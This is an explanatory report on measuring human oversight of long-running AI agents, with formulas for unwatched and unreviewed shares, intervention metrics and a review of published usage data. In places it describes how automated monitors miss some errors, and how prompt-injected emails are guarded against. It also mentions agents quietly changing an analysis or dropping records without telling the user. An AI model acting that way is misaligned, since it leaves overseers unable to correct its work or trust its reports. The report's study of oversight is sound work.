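# Human oversight of long-running AI agents: measuring unsupervised time, keeping logs, and answering for published work

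## What it means to supervise an agent that works for hours

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses software tools in a loop to pursue a goal, such as a command line for running code, a web browser, an email account or a database. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to find out why sales fell in March will query the database, search other files for missing data, try calculations and continue until it has something to deliver. Supervising it means deciding what it may do, noticing when it goes wrong, stopping it if necessary and checking what it produced. This was fairly simple when an assignment took a minute or two, but some now take most of a night, while the person who started the agent does something else.

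The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and note that the leading companies still stress different properties. OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and its choice of tools. Tools matter most for supervision because a tool call lets a mistake affect something beyond the text on a screen. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Each use of a tool is one action.

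### How a run unfolds

The language model reads the goal and the record of what has happened so far, then proposes a next step. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out that step and returns the result, and the model proposes another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) strictly distinguishes the model from the harness, since the harness determines which tools exist, which passwords the agent holds and when it has to ask permission. An agent's freedom therefore depends partly on settings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this freedom as a parameter that people can adjust for each task and tool.

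An agent can also delegate by starting other agents, called subagents, giving each a piece of the assignment and collecting the results. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define a "user" as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so an agent becomes the user of any agent it calls on. The human who assigned the work may therefore never see the instructions a subagent worked from.

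A turn is the stretch from the moment an agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In Anthropic's records of Claude Code, its coding agent, the agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. It also stopped to ask for missing passwords, clear up a vague request or get approval. People mostly interrupted to supply context or corrections, or because the agent was slow or was doing too much. Any such act that changes or halts the work under way is an intervention. A run is all the work on one assignment, including work by subagents. It may consist of dozens of turns, or just one if the agent never asks a question and nobody interrupts.

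### An overnight case

In a hypothetical case, a researcher gives an agent a dataset and a question at 22:00, asks for a written report, and goes to bed. The agent works for eight hours, during which it starts three subagents that each work for two hours. The run totals fourteen agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent. In the morning, the researcher publishes the report under their own name.

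The researcher is both the operator, who starts the agent and can stop it, and the named person, under whose name the work appears. Different people could easily hold these roles. For example, an assistant might start the run and a professor might sign the report. The operator can also be an organisation. We don't yet know what the agent could do without asking, or how carefully the researcher read the report before publishing it.

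Real arrangements come close to this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes research agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, that work overnight to improve scores on the company's evaluations and return finished code changes for review by morning. By Anthropic's account, this review is part of the routine at Nuro, whereas the invented researcher would review the work only out of conscience.

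### Why runs have grown

The most obvious reason is that models can do harder work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The best models then had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR warned in its running tally, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

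These numbers measure task difficulty, though people often misread them as running times. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully. An agent that runs for eight hours may therefore do much more work than a person does in a working day, and its supervisor may have more to check as a result.

Models have also become better at staying focused on long tasks. Anthropic reported at the launch of Claude Fable 5 that the model stays focused across millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and improves its results by using its own notes. Harnesses also stop less often to ask the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions now that software, rather than the user, checks most actions. However, a faster model finishes sooner, and subagents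 fit more work into the same hour, so a short turn can still contain a lot of activity.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports the total time OpenAI's Codex agent worked for each of the company's employees. On 11 June 2026, the median employee using it had 2.5 hours of agent turns. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only because several agents run at once. OpenAI is an extreme case, with no limits on use and a staff that knows the tools very well, and Johnston and colleagues found much lower totals elsewhere.

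### Four forms of supervision

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that nobody can approve every action once the chains of actions get long enough. As alternatives, it lists checkpoints for selected actions, monitoring while the agent works, review in batches, and AI-assisted oversight. In practice, these methods differ in what the human sees and what can still be prevented by the time they see it.

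Approving actions in advance gives the user the most control over each step. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. The user sees the proposed action and can block it, but has a poor view of where the whole run is heading. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command, while a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

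People also set limits before the work begins. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at Microsoft. Some listed things the agent must never delete or kept a file of standing instructions, while others left the default settings alone. Several felt they had little control either way. The most permissive option is auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without asking permission for each action. The overnight researcher needs a setting like this, or a monitor in their place, because an agent that stops for permission at 23:00 would otherwise wait until morning.

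Following the work live means reading the agent's actions, and often the model's stated reasoning, as they appear. The person can interrupt at any moment, but this only prevents what the agent has not yet done, so a lot depends on noticing problems quickly. The developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely followed the work live. Most never looked at the reasoning unprompted, and those who did only glanced at it. They relied on crude signs of trouble, such as a run taking oddly long. Stepping in did not always help either. One developer found that an agent that had gone off course did not recover when redirected, so the developer rewrote the instructions and started again.

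Those interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is one reason the developers saw little need to watch. There would be more reason to watch an eight-hour run, but doing so would be far more tedious, and I doubt many people would manage it.

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that reads an agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them. Claude Code began using one by default in August 2026. Anthropic says the monitor looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the human about each action. During an uneventful overnight run, the human therefore sees nothing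 and can prevent only actions they ruled out in advance or are asked to decide on. According to Anthropic's documentation, this mode also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. That removes some of the pauses in which a misunderstanding might have been noticed.

A monitor of this type guards against damage, so it can miss bad research. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset. The choice may be reasonable, but it can change which population the analysis describes. A monitor that looks for dangerous commands is unlikely to flag it, because the agent destroys nothing and sends nothing anywhere. Sun and colleagues are developing monitors that pick out the decisions a user ought to verify and point to the evidence for each. How much these monitors help depends on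 how carefully the user then checks those decisions.

That attention usually comes after the agent has finished, and Dhanorkar and colleagues heard about this form of supervision more than any other. The reviewer sees the finished product and whatever record the harness kept of how the agent made it. This record is the log, a time-stamped account of what the agent and the people around it did. A log is an audit trail if it is complete and protected enough for an outsider to reconstruct events and check them. Developers put more effort into review when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code destined for a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Even diligent reviewers found the work slow, because they had not written the code themselves and had to reread it after every round of fixes.

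A reviewer can still stop a report from going out or a code change from taking effect, but cannot unsend an email the agent sent overnight. Zhu and Cai write that when an agent asks about an irreversible action it has already taken, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

The unwatched share of an agent's work is the part done while no human was approving or following it. The unreviewed share is the part that no human checked before it took effect or was published. If the researcher slept through the run, practically all of it was unwatched, even if an automated monitor was running, because only human attention counts. A thorough check in the morning could still bring the unreviewed share of the report close to zero. Someone who watches the commands scroll past all night but never tests a calculation leaves the calculations unreviewed.

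### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision developers make, separate from how capable the model is. They sort agents into five levels according to the role left to the user.

| Role of the user | Who leads the work | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Control the whole workflow and accept or reject each suggestion |
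| Collaborator | User and agent both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks the user's advice | Give feedback, pause the agent and request changes, often without a way to take over |
| Approver | The agent acts alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs consent | Supply passwords, approve or refuse |
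| Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang use "operator" for the most involved of their five types of user, someone who stays in control throughout. Here the word covers anyone who starts an agent and can stop it, however little they do in between. The sleeping researcher is an operator by this definition, but in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme they would be an approver or an observer, depending on how the agent is built.

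The roles describe what a system allows a person to do, which may differ from what the person does. An observer may not be watching, and an approver may be asleep, which can affect the result. In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's example of the approver role, an agent that needs a key to an analysis tool asks the user for it, and if the user has none, changes the analysis to do without it. An agent designed to treat silence as a refusal would do the same while the user slept, and the user would learn of the change from the report or the log, if they looked. The scheme also has no separate role for the person who checks the finished work the next day, though that check is the most important part of overseeing an overnight run.

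### Answering for the work

Sun and colleagues observe that users who delegate are still responsible, since they must judge whether the agent's choices served their goals. "Responsibility" has several meanings. Accountability is the duty to explain a piece of work, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for what happened. Under many theories, this depends on what the person knew and could control. Legal liability is an obligation the law can enforce, such as paying compensation or a fine.

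Suppose the agent did drop the incomplete records, and the published report therefore describes the wrong population. The researcher owes readers an explanation and a correction, even if they were asleep when it happened. Their blame is harder to judge, and may depend on whether a reasonable check of the log would have revealed the omission. They may not be legally liable if nobody relied on the report and no rule required a check.

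## How to calculate the share of an agent's time that nobody supervised

The basic calculation is a division. Take all the time the agent spent working, remove every interval in which a human was approving or following its actions, and divide what remains by the total:

unwatched share = agent time outside any interval of human supervision ÷ total agent time

If an agent works for ten hours and someone watches it for two, the unwatched share is 80%. A second person watching during the same two hours doesn't change the share, because the formula counts each watched hour once, however many people were watching.

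The hard part is deciding what counts as agent time and what counts as supervision. The overnight case shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the researcher instead follows the main agent for a total of 45 minutes, split between late evening and early morning. The run still totals fourteen agent-hours, eight of them by the main agent.

### Clock time, agent-hours and waiting

The run lasted eight hours, and someone followed it for 45 minutes, so the unwatched share by clock time is 7.25 ÷ 8, or about 91%. Counting agent-hours adds the subagents' six hours, which nobody followed, and raises the share to 13.25 ÷ 14, or about 95%. The difference between the two measures grows as agents delegate more. With thirty subagents working two hours each, the share would still be 91% by clock time but 99% by agent-hours.

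Clock time is also ambiguous when several agents are running. The 91% figure comes from counting a minute as supervised if the researcher was following any agent. If the 45 minutes fell while all four were working, nobody was following the other three. A stricter rule would count a minute as supervised only if someone was following every active agent, and the unwatched share would then be 100%. Agent-hours avoid this problem and are the better default for runs that use subagents.

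Clock time is still useful for estimating how long a mistake could go unnoticed, though the longest gap is a better measure of that than the share. A researcher who watches from 22:00 to 22:30 and again from 05:45 to 06:00 leaves the agent unsupervised for 91% of the night, in a single gap of seven and a quarter hours. Nine five-minute checks spread evenly through the night would give the same share, with no gap longer than an hour.

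The effect of leaving out idle time varies between runs. If the main agent spent two hours waiting for its subagents, leaving out the wait reduces the total to twelve agent-hours and the unwatched share to 94%. The effect is much larger if a single agent works from 22:00 to 23:00, asks for permission, and waits until 06:00 for an answer. If the researcher followed it for 45 minutes of the hour it worked, the unwatched share is 91% with the wait included and 25% without it. The lower figure is the fair one because there was nothing to supervise during the seven-hour wait.

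A sensible rule is to leave out time the agent spends waiting for a human and count time when a command it started is still running. A three-hour simulation uses computing power and writes files whether or not the model is producing text.

### Which supervision counts

Approvals are hard to include in a measure of time because an agent usually stops while it waits for one. A calculation that leaves out idle time therefore leaves out the time a human spends reviewing. Someone who spends ten seconds approving each of 400 actions works for more than an hour, but none of that time is counted. The simplest remedy is to treat the running time of each approved action as supervised. The unsupervised share in this example is then close to zero, even if the person approved the actions carelessly.

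Being available to step in is different from watching. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on which a "human-in-the-loop" system acts only if a person approves, while a "human-on-the-loop" system acts unless a person stops it. A researcher asleep beside a phone with a stop button could claim to be on the loop. If that counted as supervision, the unwatched share would fall from 95% to zero even though nobody saw what the agent did during that time.

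Automated monitors and instructions written in advance don't count as supervision, because only human attention does. An operator can report the monitor separately, for example by saying that no person watched 95% of the work and that a monitor covered all of it.

The intervals counted as supervised often overstate how long someone was watching. Software can record that a window was open, but the person may have been away from the desk. The calculated unsupervised share is therefore a minimum, unless people also supervise in ways that leave no record.

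### Counting actions, and weighting them

An agent may take 200 actions in one hour and five in the next, so the unwatched share by actions can differ from the share by agent-hours. Suppose the overnight run contains 400 actions, and the researcher was following during 50 of them. The unwatched share by actions is 350 ÷ 400, or about 88%. This is lower than the share by agent-hours because the researcher happened to be following during a busy stretch.

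An operator may want to give more weight to actions that could do more damage. Lassiter and Bent list a safety metric that grades rule violations by severity, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The same scale can be used for possible harm. Suppose 360 of the overnight actions could do little harm, 30 could do moderate harm, and 10, such as sending an email or overwriting the original data, could do serious harm. The weighted share that nobody supervised depends on which 50 actions the researcher saw, and even more on the weights.

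| The 50 actions the researcher followed | Unwatched share, equal weights | Weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | Weights 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All low-harm | 88% | 89% | 97% |
| 40 low-harm and all 10 high-harm | 88% | 83% | 37% |

On the published scale, a serious action counts only four times as much as a trivial one, so the hundreds of trivial actions still make up most of the total. The steeper scale gives the researcher more credit for being present during serious actions, but there is no mathematical reason to choose 100 over 50 or 500. Anyone who publishes a weighted share should also publish the weights and the unweighted figure.

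Someone also has to sort the actions, and the obvious criteria can fail. Dropping incomplete records made the report wrong, yet most people would classify that action as low harm.

### The unreviewed share

The formula for review has the same form, but a check counts only if it comes before the work takes effect or the named person publishes it:

unreviewed share = work that no human checked in time ÷ all work

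If the researcher checks 60 of the 400 actions before publishing the report, the unreviewed share is 340 ÷ 400, or 85%. If five of those 60 were emails that the agent had already sent, the check came too late to stop them, so they count as unreviewed and the share rises to 345 ÷ 400, or about 86%.

The unreviewed share can also be calculated in units other than actions, such as findings. A researcher who ignores most of the log but recalculates 24 of the report's 30 findings from the original data can truthfully describe 20% of the findings as unreviewed. That figure is probably more useful to a reader of the report, but nearly useless to someone worried about what the agent did to the database along the way.

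The only reliable way to find the share of actions that received no human attention is to mark each action as watched, reviewed, both or neither, and count those marked neither. Multiplying the unwatched share by the unreviewed share gives about 74% here, but this assumes that the researcher chose what to check without regard to what they had already watched. If they checked only actions they hadn't watched live, 290 of the 400 actions, or about 73%, received no attention. If their check included all 50 actions they had watched, the figure is 85%.

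A low unreviewed share guarantees good work only if the reviewer catches errors, a matter for separate evidence. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, a mathematical model of delegated AI work, shows how the two interact:

quality after review = quality before + (share wrong × share of errors caught when checked × share checked)

Suppose that 20 of the 400 overnight actions contained errors, and that the researcher catches 65% of the errors in whatever they check. If they check 15% of the actions, they will find about two errors and miss about 18. In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time and the reviewer also catches 65% of the errors in the work they check. The reviewer must then check at least 85% of the output to bring it up to 80% correct. These calculations assume that the reviewer chooses what to check at random. A reviewer who knows where mistakes tend to occur will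 do better.

### Why a median misleads

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 turns in a month, of which 990 last 45 seconds and 10 last 45 minutes. The short turns add up to about 12.4 hours and the long ones to 7.5 hours, so one per cent of the turns contain about 38% of the time. A reader who saw only the median turn, 45 seconds, could wrongly conclude that the agent hardly ever works alone for long.

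Other common summaries do no better. The mean is 72 seconds. Even the 99th percentile is 45 seconds if calculated as in Lassiter and Bent's survey, by sorting the 1,000 times from shortest to longest and taking the 990th.

Counting unwatched turns can understate unwatched time, because people tend to stay for short turns and leave during long ones. If 99% of turns last 45 seconds, 1% last 45 minutes, and people watch only the short ones, they leave 1% of turns but 38% of the time unwatched. Averaging the unwatched share of each turn also gives 1%, because a 45-second turn counts as much as a 45-minute one. Dividing total unwatched time by total agent time gives the correct 38%.

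A median across users has the same weakness, since a few heavy users may account for most of the agent-hours. Any company that can calculate this median can also calculate the total time in turns longer than, say, half an hour, which would be far more informative.

### The limit set by parallel work

An outsider can sometimes put a minimum on the unwatched share without seeing any record of supervision. Let r be the number of agent-hours worked for every hour of human working time. Someone who follows one agent at a time covers at most one agent-hour in an hour, during which the agents complete r. That person therefore covers at most 1/r of the work:

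unwatched share ≥ 1 − 1/r

The limit applies only when r is greater than 1. In the overnight run, r is 14 ÷ 8, or 1.75. A researcher who moved from agent to agent all night without a break would leave at least 43% of the agent-hours unwatched.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August, taking a workday as eight hours. If each person watches one agent at a time, people could have watched at most 1 ÷ 3.1, or about 32%, of that work, so at least 68% went unwatched.

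This assumes, very generously, that the researchers spent all day following agents. If they spent a quarter of their time on it, the minimum rises to 92%. OpenAI also notes that its figures cover most but not all agent use, so the true ratio may be higher than 3.1.

Some other assumptions could lower the figure. If researchers worked ten-hour days, or if a fifth of the recorded agent time was idle, r would fall to about 2.5 and the minimum to 60%. Supervision by people outside the research organisation would lower it further. The assumption most open to dispute is that a person follows one agent at a time. Someone who can follow m agents at once covers up to m/r of the work, so following two at once would reduce the minimum to 35%. Following four would reduce it to zero, although a person with four windows open can read only one at a time.

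The calculation also assumes that agents are spread evenly over people, so it understates the unwatched share when use is uneven. Ten researchers who each work eight hours and together run 248 agent-hours have the same ratio of 3.1. If nine of them run four agent-hours each, the tenth runs 212. The nine can watch all 36 of their agent-hours but the tenth can watch only 8, so at least 82% of the total goes unwatched unless the nine help the tenth. Use at OpenAI is very uneven. Johnston and colleagues found 71 agent-hours at the 99th percentile, of which an employee could follow at most 11% in an eight-hour day.

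This limit doesn't apply to review, because reading a record of the work can take much less time than doing the work. To check everything at a ratio of 3.1, people would have to review each agent-hour in about 19 minutes and do nothing else all day. That may be feasible for a tidy code change with good tests, but it probably isn't for an unfamiliar statistical analysis.

### Counting interventions

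Many evaluations count how often a human stepped in, which is easier to record than attention. Lassiter and Bent give two formulas. They barely define the symbols, but the natural reading is:

intervention rate = tasks with at least one intervention ÷ all tasks

interventions per step = all interventions ÷ all steps the agents took

If 20 runs contain 8,000 steps in total, and people intervene 12 times across 5 of those runs, the intervention rate is 25% of runs. There are 0.0015 interventions per step, or about one every 667 steps.

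The intervention rate per task rises as tasks get longer, even if the agent is no worse. An agent that needs correcting at one step in a thousand will need at least one correction in about 10% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Comparing per-task rates from two periods is therefore misleading if people gave the agent longer tasks in the second. Measuring interventions per step avoids this problem, though the result still depends on how finely the software divides the work into steps.

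The definition of an intervention also matters. Lassiter and Bent include manual approvals as well as corrective acts such as undoing the agent's work. Here, an intervention has to change or stop the run. A person who approved 400 actions and changed nothing would have 400 interventions under their definition and none under ours.

Intervention counts become more useful when combined with success. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define the task completion rate under at most k interventions:

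completion rate at k = tasks completed with no more than k interventions ÷ all tasks attempted

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without help, two with one intervention each and one with three, and fails the other three. If k is the maximum number of interventions allowed per task, the completion rate is 40% at k = 0, 60% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 3, and more help doesn't raise it further. The curve is flat when an agent either completes tasks alone or fails, and steep when it can complete many tasks but needs help to do so.

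Kolluri and colleagues also add up the interventions on all successful tasks, for a total of five in this example, and call this the human-in-the-loop load. They exclude failed tasks, even if the agent asked for approval fifty times before giving up. They reason that a real user would soon notice the lack of progress and abandon the task. That is plausible, but the user would still have spent time on the task before abandoning it.

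Kolluri and colleagues studied a security system that asks for approval when an agent's next action may have been influenced by untrusted text, such as an email containing hidden instructions. They ran agents on benchmark tasks involving banking, travel and office work. No humans took part, and the researchers counted the actions that would have triggered a request and assumed that a person would approve each one. Their new agent, which takes the security rules into account when it plans, reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with an earlier design. The experiments measured how often the system would need to ask someone, not how well that person would judge the requests.

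The number of human interventions can change even when the agent's work stays the same. In one of their examples, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring an action that needs approval. The user can approve the ten actions separately or declare the whole email trustworthy at the start, which reduces ten interventions to one. This saves some tedium if the email is harmless, but leaves the user nine fewer chances to notice if it isn't.

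Published figures of this kind often have different denominators. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which is a completion rate at k = 0. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Because this figure excludes failed tasks, it does not give the share of all four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed alone. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks and needed help with half of those successes, the completion rate at k = 0 would be 30%.

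### How long an agent can run alone

Operators also want to know when they should next look. Azevedo's model includes an estimate of this, called autonomy time. It pictures a workflow whose output is correct a certain share of the time. As conditions change, quality gradually sinks until it falls below the lowest level the operator will accept. The expected time until then is:

autonomy time = quality buffer ÷ rate of drift

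The buffer is the best quality the workflow can sustain, minus the lowest acceptable quality, minus an allowance for complexity. The allowance is needed because a workflow that involves more choices is harder to control.

Azevedo gives an example based on a reconstructed software workflow, in which one agent writes code, another reviews it, and three checks run in parallel before a final decision to accept it. The workflow can sustain output that is 86% correct, and the minimum is 75%. Subtracting 4.6 percentage points for complexity leaves a buffer of 6.4 points. Quality falls by 1.2 points per unit of time, so the autonomy time is 6.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 5.3 units. Azevedo doesn't specify how long a unit is, so the workflow could run unsupervised for about five days if the unit is a day, but only about five hours if it is an hour.

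The answer is very sensitive to the inputs, and few operators know the quality of their agents' work to within two percentage points. If the operator raises the minimum quality from 75% to 80%, the autonomy time falls to about 1.2 units. At 82% the buffer is negative, so the workflow can't sustain the required quality for any length of time.

The 5.3 units are also an average, and a cautious operator would check well before that much time had passed. In the model, quality fluctuates as it drifts, and a few workflows last much longer than the rest. These raise the average, so more than half of the workflows would fall below the minimum before 5.3 units had passed.

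Azevedo acknowledges other weak assumptions, namely that the drift is steady, the reviewer always catches the same proportion of errors, each result is either right or wrong, and the agents never adapt to the reviewer. Even in tests on data simulated from these same assumptions, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. Correcting for that would reduce 5.3 units to about 4.4.

The model is most useful for a workflow that runs every day, because its operator can estimate the drift from past results. The overnight researcher has only one run, so there are no past results to use. The model also doesn't cover sudden failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong table at 02:00, because they don't involve drift.

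### What a low intervention count can mean

A run can have zero interventions because it went so well that an attentive person found nothing to correct, or because that person was asleep while it went badly.

Some scoring systems make this worse by counting human effort only as a negative. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index for personal agents that subtracts a penalty for the burden of oversight from the value of the agent's work. The burden is a weighted sum of how often people intervene, how long they spend supervising, how difficult their decisions are, and how much auditing they do. If the work scores 0.6 and the penalty is 0.2, the total is 0.4. If the user then stops overseeing the agent, the penalty disappears and the total rises to 0.6, even though the agent has done nothing differently.

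Wu and colleagues intend the burden to represent how much oversight an agent requires, and an agent that requires less is better. But intervention counts and supervision times measure how much oversight people gave, which may be more or less than the agent needed. If the quality of the work falls, the other half of the index should reflect it, provided that someone is still checking the quality.

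Interventions can also become rare because something else is correcting the agent, which Azevedo calls masking. If an agent's work is 67% correct and an automated reviewer catches 70% of its errors, the human receives work that is 90% correct and has little reason to step in. They may then trust the agent with more than it can handle, including tasks the reviewer doesn't cover. Azevedo proposes recording quality both before and after correction. Anthropic reports ninefold longer stretches between interruptions, and this figure calls for similar caution because software now does most of the checking.

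A better measure divides interventions by the time people spent watching. Suppose the researcher corrected the main agent once during their 45 minutes. That is 1.3 interventions per watched hour, and at that rate the 13.25 unwatched agent-hours would have contained about 18 more occasions to step in. Dividing by all fourteen agent-hours gives one intervention every fourteen hours, which looks excellent even though nobody was watching for most of that time. One correction is weak evidence for the projection of 18, and the start of a run may need more corrections than the rest because that is when misunderstandings come to light.

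Even if the researcher had made no corrections, the evidence would still be weak. If occasions to intervene arise at random, seeing none in 45 minutes is compatible with a true rate as high as four an hour, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about thirty watched hours without an intervention to show that the rate was below one every ten hours. Few people will watch one agent for that long, but an organisation can pool the watched hours of many people doing similar work. It can also pick unwatched stretches at random from the logs and have someone count the points at which they would have stepped in.

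## What companies' own usage records show

A company that provides an agent can record when each turn began and ended, which actions the user approved and when the user interrupted, but it can rarely tell whether anyone was watching in between. Published usage figures therefore measure how long agents work and how often people visibly step in, but not what share of that time nobody was watching.

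Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, draws on two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow complete sessions, so it knows how long the agent worked and when the user intervened. Nearly all of this work is software development. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into sessions. For each call, it can see the action and the conversation that led up to it, but not what the agent did next.

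### How long agents work before stopping

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work, and notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users can lower this figure even if nobody changes their habits. If newcomers double the number of turns but never run an agent for long, the new 99.9th percentile is the old 99.8th. The same effect could have hidden part of the earlier rise.

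*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, gives newer figures, drawn from the Claude Code records of companies that use the Jellyfish analytics service. In spring 2026, the median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile was 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. The last figure is about twice Anthropic's January peak, but the two samples cover different users. The analysis counts any turn that starts and ends within the same minute as one minute long, so its median is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds.

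Some of the longest turns contained very little work. In a small sample, jellyfishresearch found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another checked on something every ten minutes and produced no output. Both ran unsupervised for hours, but they did far less that needed supervision than an agent editing code for the same amount of time.

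In the same analysis, supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns, against 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. "Low" means that the user was active for at most 30% of the time. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only typing counts as activity. A user who types instructions for two minutes is active for two thirds of the time if the agent then works for one minute, but for only 2% if it works for 94 minutes. Much of the contrast would therefore appear even if people behaved identically in short and long turns. A user who silently read every action would also count as barely involved.

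Turn lengths also leave out parallel work, so a user with several short turns under way may be leaving more work unwatched than one with a single long turn. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Between the start and middle of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

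### How experienced users supervise

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the rate was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as users gradually coming to trust the agent, but notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may only have taken a while to change the setting. People who dislike working with an agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions, which would raise the rate even if no individual became more trusting.

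Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance and have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data fit this explanation and others. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input. Their turns may also be longer, which would raise the rate per turn even if they interrupted no more often per hour.

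An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment. In the 91% of turns without one, the user may have been reading every line or not watching at all.

The agent prompts some of the supervision. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. They may also have become less common since August 2026, when Claude Code switched to a default mode that encourages the agent to continue without asking.

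Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each session had succeeded. Because the intervention figure is an average across sessions, it doesn't show that people intervened less on the most difficult tasks. If Claude judged success correctly, though, the two figures make it less likely that staff were simply neglecting work that was going badly.

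### Why 73% is an upper bound

In the sample of individual tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified each call by reading it in context, and Anthropic's researchers checked some of the results by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, because a conversation can contain a person's words without that person directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads messages from people who may not know it exists.

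Almost all the errors overstate human involvement, so the true figure is probably lower than 73%. If a tenth of the calls that Claude labelled as involving a human did not involve one, the figure would be about 66%. "Involved in some way" is also a looser standard than supervision as this report uses the term.

The 73% figure is little help in estimating the unreviewed share, because Claude could judge only what appeared in the context of the call. A customer may have people approving actions in a separate system that Anthropic can't see, or reviewing the finished work later.

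People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users, who supervise less closely, may set more of the complex tasks.

Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The percentages don't show how many of these had a human involved.

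### Agent time and human help at OpenAI

OpenAI reported on 6 September 2026 that its research organisation had 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. If each person follows one agent at a time, at least 68% of agent running time is unwatched. The company calculated agent-workdays by adding up the agents' running time and dividing it into eight-hour days, so the figure does not rely on a model's judgement. Before June, agents' total working time was still below that of humans.

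For this ratio, OpenAI counts every member of its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Use is also very uneven. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Spending doesn't directly measure how long agents run, but the gap suggests a minority of researchers run many of the agents, which would leave even more work unwatched.

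The figures on human help required more judgement. OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine researchers' tasks and judge whether the agent had succeeded. It then grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a human would need to do them. In the six months to July, humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. The agent itself may have finished these tasks in much less time.

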